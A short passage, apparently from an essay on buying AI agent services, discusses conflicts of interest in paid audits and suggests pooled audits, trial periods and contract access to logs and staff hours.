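Payment also complicates outside audits. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a buyer who pays for a private audit has no reason to share it. Buyers could split the cost of auditing a product that many of them use. A small shop could skip the auditor and ask for a month's trial on its own requests, including some at night. The contract could let the shop see the logs and the hours of any staff who help the agent.
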